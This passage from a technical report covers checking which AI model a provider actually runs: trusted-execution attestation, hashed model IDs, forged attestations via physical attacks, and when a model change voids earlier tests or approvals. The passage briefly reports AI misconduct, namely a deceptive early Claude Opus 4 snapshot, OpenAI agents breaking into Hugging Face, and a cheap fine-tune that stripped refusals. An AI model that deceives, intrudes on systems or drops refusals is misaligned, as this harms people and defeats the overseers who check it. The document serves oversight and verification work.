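1. The provider encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, and both send them to a TEE whose attestation they have checked.
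2. The TEE hashes the model, code and questions, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes to the score.
3. When the provider later serves the model from a TEE, the software there hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the audited ones.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt and the answer to the model and its score.

The provider can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them, and the weights stay hidden from the auditor. The TEE also detects when the provider deploys the wrong version by mistake.

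Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which couldn't use a GPU.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on a processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost of inference in the TEE as 2.2 times that of processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The 2.2 matches their table, but 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that penalty came from running without a GPU, and they expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Zhou and colleagues report an overhead of under 7%, which suggests the increase could be much smaller.

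As an optional step, a TEE can quantize the provider's model and certify which original the smaller copy came from, so that the auditor tests the copy while customers use the original. This calls for caution because the certified copy may still behave differently from the original. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%, although the two also ran with different context sizes.

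*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal with nearly the same name, would have auditors issue certificates that many deployments can reuse. A certificate for private weights might give their score on a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Users who saw the same hash in the certificate and in a service's attestation would then know that the score applies to the model they are using, even though they can't inspect it. Imamura's prototype only scanned a Python program for security flaws.

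A developer could run many such audits and publish only the favorable results. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the test and its settings themselves rather than accept whichever certificates the developer offers.

### Putting the hash in a closed model's name

One proposal would let outsiders eventually check a closed developer's claims, even if they can't today. The developer would publish a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's ID. It would run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, which would record the full transcripts and the hashes of all inputs. It would also put the exact files in escrow and commit to when they would become public, for example once public models are ahead of this one on every risk the developer tracks.

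If a provider was honest, its customers could see immediately from the hash that a version had changed. Escrow would deter dishonest providers, because after the release anyone could hash the files, replay the recorded tests on deterministic software and compare the answers. A developer that published a false hash in 2026 would risk exposure a few years later.

That may be too late for customers who relied on the claim before then. Until the files are released, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof has to connect the hash to the running service. The release condition could also cause disputes, because people would have to agree that public models had overtaken the escrowed one. Whoever holds the files also becomes another target for thieves.

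The developer would also have to choose what to hash. A hash of the weights alone would presumably be identical for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, even though their safeguards differ. An ID used to support safety claims would need to cover the filters and routing rules too.

### Approved values and frequent updates

Providers usually publish the values that their own attestations must match. A match shows that the provider is running what it said it would run, but that system may still be bad. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it can be traced to something concrete, such as an audit or code that anyone can read.

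Cohere says its software is open and that anyone can rebuild it to reproduce the approved measurements. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a public log of every release's measurements. Such a log makes it hard for a provider to deploy a harmful version and hide it afterwards, but it doesn't show that anyone has inspected the software.

Anything the measurement leaves out can still affect the answers. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious. In one, the system read configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have made it run other code without changing the attestation. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. A setting that selects the weights or the system prompt would create the same weakness for model identity if the system read it after the measurement.

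Updates make the list of approved values laborious to maintain. NVIDIA warns in *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* that any change to the operating system, drivers or serving program produces new measurements. Someone has to record and approve these before the machine gets the keys that decrypt the weights. Security flaws add to the work because chip makers stop trusting old firmware when flaws are found, and Imamura's certificates would then need reissuing as well.

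One customer-side program, hermes-agent, refuses to connect after a change until a person has reviewed the new value, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services every day. This is the safe choice, but it means any routine update can cause an outage. Customers who tire of outages may start approving new values without looking at them.

### Requests that go to other machines

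An attestation describes one TEE, and a provider can run others. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model on the same hardware without changing the first machine's attestation. A client can encrypt each request with the attested key so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. This doesn't help when that machine is a gateway that forwards requests to other machines.

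When the registry examined the gateway of NEAR AI, a provider of attested inference, in spring 2026, the gateway checked that the next machine was a genuine, up-to-date Intel TEE but had no list of approved software for it. On 5 May, hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and detected that the service had substituted Qwen3.5-122B by comparing the requested and served model names. The registry doesn't give a cause, and an automatic redirect from a retired model is one innocent possibility.

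Customers also need to run the check on the connection they use. Cohere's app shows a green shield beside each protected model, but Cohere's *Verifying Deployment* warns that this is only a status display. The shield doesn't prove which environment answered a particular request.

### Forged attestations

All of these checks depend on the secret keys in the chips. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a false statement about any software, and Gloria Z notes that this includes the manufacturer. Bednar thinks collusion is unlikely because a company like Intel would risk its reputation to help a small provider. That is probably good enough for an insurer, but it is less reassuring for an international treaty on AI, where a government might pressure its own chip makers.

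NEAR AI now has Intel verify its attestations, so the company that checks them is separate from the one that runs the machines. But Intel also makes the processors, so customers still depend on Intel.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys without the manufacturer's help. The best-known attack, TEE.fail, affected current Intel and AMD server processors and, as Imamura notes, needed equipment costing less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged a statement with nonsensical measurements, which still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran GPU work outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's attestation.

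Intel (2025) didn't promise a fix, replying that its products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and said the company planned no mitigations. A separate Intel notice (2025) advises customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can show during attestation which machines they control.

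Physical attacks are a particular problem for model identity because the provider is the party most likely to cheat, and it may keep the servers in its own building. Imamura suggests using machines that belong to a neutral party, such as a large cloud company with tightly guarded data centres. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. This makes the result more trustworthy but the weights less safe, since breaking any one of the TEEs could expose them.

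The insurer could reasonably give more weight to an attestation from a provider that rents its servers from a cloud company than to one from a provider that owns them, unless the cloud company is itself selling the model. For an open model, the insurer could also replay a sample of answers with Token-DiFR. A provider that forged an attestation to hide a cheaper model would then still have to make that model's answers pass the replay check.

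## Deciding whether earlier tests and approvals still apply

When a verifier finds that a model has changed, they have to decide whether each earlier test result still holds. That depends on which behaviour the test measured and whether the change could have affected it. Discarding every result after every change is impractical, since even a backend label can keep changing, and ignoring changes is unsafe.

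### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A simple rule such as "tests stay valid while less than 1% of the weights change" would reject some tests that still apply and accept some that no longer do. Quantizing a model to 8 bits alters nearly all of its weights but, as described earlier, may barely change its exam scores. A very small fine-tune can do far more damage. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. A new system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing any weights. Comparing file hashes doesn't solve the problem either, because converting a model to another file format can change its hash without altering the weights.

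Limits on changes in behaviour work better, but a limit on a single average is not enough. A model can get the same exam score as before but stop refusing requests it used to refuse, so each behaviour that an approval depends on needs its own test and limit.

### Tests of a model that customers never received

Sometimes the tested model and the released one differ from the start. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put the model second. It belonged to an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement noted, not to the weights that people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. If Meta had published a hash of the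 tested weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded the released files could have detected the mismatch.

OpenAI's o3 is harder to interpret. In December 2024, a preview version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The version released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released version was a different model. The released model also had less computation available per question, could take images as input, and had been fine-tuned for chat. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly.

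Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop each difference caused. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort it answered only 37, mostly easier ones, so that setting can't be compared with the preview. ARC Prize added a notice to its original post that the released o3 was not the model it had tested. More testers could do the same with little effort.

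Outside safety evaluators have had the same problem. In May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the underlying issue in later snapshots. Apollo had therefore tested a version that customers never received, and the evidence for the fix came from Anthropic.

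A year later, the evaluation nonprofit METR did get to test the final version of a model, the last checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). It accessed both through an endpoint, so it still relied on OpenAI to say which weights the endpoint was running. OpenAI also had to approve the published report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test early versions as well, but they need to record which version each result belongs to and repeat the tests that customers will rely on.

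### What the law counts as a change

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against those requirements. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

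CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that EU product guidance doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The Act also exempts changes in a system that keeps learning after its release, if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

Routine updates are the difficult cases. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, which changes accuracy greatly. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to define the assessment broadly. In June 2026, the European Commission was still working on guidelines for such cases, and EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. William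 Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. A company that modified a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore reach the threshold after training it on about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning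 on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 25,000 tokens, or one 200-millionth of that. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

This threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write the documentation, but it would be a poor guide to whether old safety tests still apply, because fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals could fall far below it. The threshold also doesn't cover a developer's changes to its own model.

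California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. These companies also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two developers could treat the same update differently. The law's explicit duty to publish a justification applies to material changes to the safety framework, not to the model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore slightly overstate the law when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify substantial modifications.

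The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any listed change that passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan are still subject to the ordinary rules.

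| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Complete a new conformity assessment |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | A significant modification by another company, usually using over a third of the original training computation | Document the modification, and notify the Commission if the model poses systemic risk |
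| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
| FDA rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Get a new authorisation, unless an authorised plan covers the change |

SB 53 requires public notice, and the Commission's guidelines require notice to the regulator in some cases. The high-risk and FDA rules require new evidence about the changed product. None of the four specifically requires a hash, an attestation or an outside test to prove that the model now running is the approved one. Regulators can demand a company's records, but a hospital using the product may see only a version number.

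### Ways to keep an approval current

The simplest option is to retest on a schedule. This needs no cooperation from the provider, and the customer knows in advance how much work it will take. If a clinician takes three minutes to grade an answer, a test with 1,000 answers takes 50 hours, which a hospital might manage every quarter but not every day. Scheduled retesting can easily miss short-lived changes. A test run every 30 days has only a 13% chance of falling within a change that lasts four days, about as long as the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted.

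Retesting after every change closes that gap, but only if the customer learns about the changes. The cost depends heavily on what counts as a change. Logprob tracking found 0.86 large shifts per endpoint per year in 2025. A hospital could afford a full retest for each of those, but not for every new backend label. A sensible compromise is to run a small automatic test after every alarm and involve clinicians only if an important behaviour has changed.

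Providers can reduce this work by testing a change before they release it. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method that replays earlier conversations with a candidate model to estimate how it will behave after launch (AI Brief, *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting*, 2026). A hospital could similarly test the new version on its own saved questions if the provider offers it early enough.

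Approving a range of changes in advance moves much of the work to the beginning. The provider can then update quickly without negotiating each time, and the customer knows which tests each update has to pass. But whoever writes the plan has to foresee the changes. If the plan is too narrow, the provider will soon need to make changes it doesn't cover. A broad plan may allow combinations of changes that nobody tested together.

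The newest option is to give auditors continuing access inside the company. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

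This kind of access takes a lot of skilled labour. METR's study of a single question, how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public saw only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to supply the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", as White wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026).

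OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

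People inside a company could check a model's identity better than any outsider. They could hash the files that evaluators tested, compare them with the files on the servers, and read the internal log of every release. But METR's study and the Apollo and Transluce pilots were designed to answer other questions. Customers shouldn't assume that embedded evaluators have checked which model is running unless a published report describes that check.

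### Safety fixes that cannot wait

All of these arrangements can slow urgent repairs. If a medical assistant answers 50,000 questions a day and gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, a two-week review would allow about 70 more dangerous answers. OpenAI's overnight prompt change to GPT-4o shows how quickly a provider can act when it doesn't need permission. Under US medical device rules, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a health risk generally has to report the correction within 10 working days of starting it, so the report can follow the repair.

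But a fix is also an untested change. If a new filter wrongly blocked one question in 1,000, the same assistant would turn away 50 people a day, some of whom might need urgent help. Providers can also be wrong about what counts as an improvement, as Anthropic was when it told Claude Code to be less wordy. If a provider could skip approval by calling an update a safety fix, it would have an incentive to label other updates that way too.

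Quick fixes can also destroy evidence. Regulators in Europe and the United States took action after reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

Waiting seems more dangerous than acting before testing is complete, provided that the exception is narrow. Returning to an earlier approved version is the safest fix because its test results already exist. Switching off a faulty feature is usually the next best choice. A provider that has to write a new filter or prompt could release it immediately, but it should save the old configuration, tell customers the same day, and complete the missing tests within a fixed period. If the tests fail or the period runs out, the exception should end.

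### An approved medical assistant after three changes

A hypothetical assistant reads patients' messages to a hospital, marks the urgent ones and drafts replies. The approved version caught 965 of 1,000 urgent test messages. Its change plan permits lower numerical precision if the share of urgent messages it catches falls by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and edits to the system prompt if the assistant still passes a set of safety tests. The plan doesn't cover new weights.

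The provider first reduces the **precision** from 16 bits to 8. It should supply the hash of the approved weights, the hash of the converted file, and enough detail for an auditor to repeat the conversion. This shows where the new file came from, but not that it works equally well, so the provider also runs both versions on the same 1,000 urgent messages. Suppose the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 8 that the old one missed. The net loss is

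(12 − 8) / 1,000 = 0.4 percentage points

The uncertainty depends mainly on the 20 messages on which the versions disagree. The standard error is about √20 / 1,000, or 0.45 points. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the true loss is below 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.45, or about 1.1 points, so the change passes. With 200 messages and the same rates of disagreement, this limit would be about 2 points, and the change would fail for lack of evidence. The auditor should also run the approved version twice to see how often its answers differ between runs, and check that the 8-bit version doesn't mark too many ordinary messages as urgent.

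Next, the provider adds a sentence to the **system prompt** telling the assistant to keep replies under 80 words. The weights' hash still matches, and an attestation that covered only the weights would match too. The provider has to supply the full text of the old and new prompts and the date of the switch. The main risk is that short replies leave out warnings, so clinicians check 300 replies to patients with symptoms such as chest pain. If every reply tells the patient to seek emergency help, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replies would omit that advice. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies. The urgent-message test also needs repeating, because the model reads the new sentence before every message. Tests of encryption and staff logins don't need repeating.

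Finally, the provider fine-tunes the **weights** on new guidelines for treating strokes. This change is outside the plan, so the provider needs a new authorisation and should keep the approved version running until it gets one. The evidence should include the new hash, the parent model's hash, a record of the training data, and the full set of approval tests. Those tests must cover subjects unrelated to strokes, such as whether the assistant still refuses to prescribe restricted drugs. Some of the test messages should be new, in case the old ones got into the training data.

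As with monitoring, the provider has to compare each new version with the approved one, not just with the previous one. Otherwise, three changes that each lowered the assistant's score by 1 point would all pass a limit of 1.5 points and leave it 3 points worse.

After the new authorisation, the hospital still needs evidence that the authorised weights are the ones in use. The best evidence would be an attestation that covers the weights, serving software and system prompt. The fallback is to monitor the model's answers against those saved during the acceptance test.

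The hospital also has to check other systems that use the assistant's results. In one of CERRE's examples, a provider updates a program that estimates the risk of surgery, and the update stays within its approved plan. A separate alarm system on the ward uses those estimates to set how closely it monitors each patient. The alarm may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. If the hospital's assistant passes its urgent marks to an appointment-scheduling program, that program needs retesting too.
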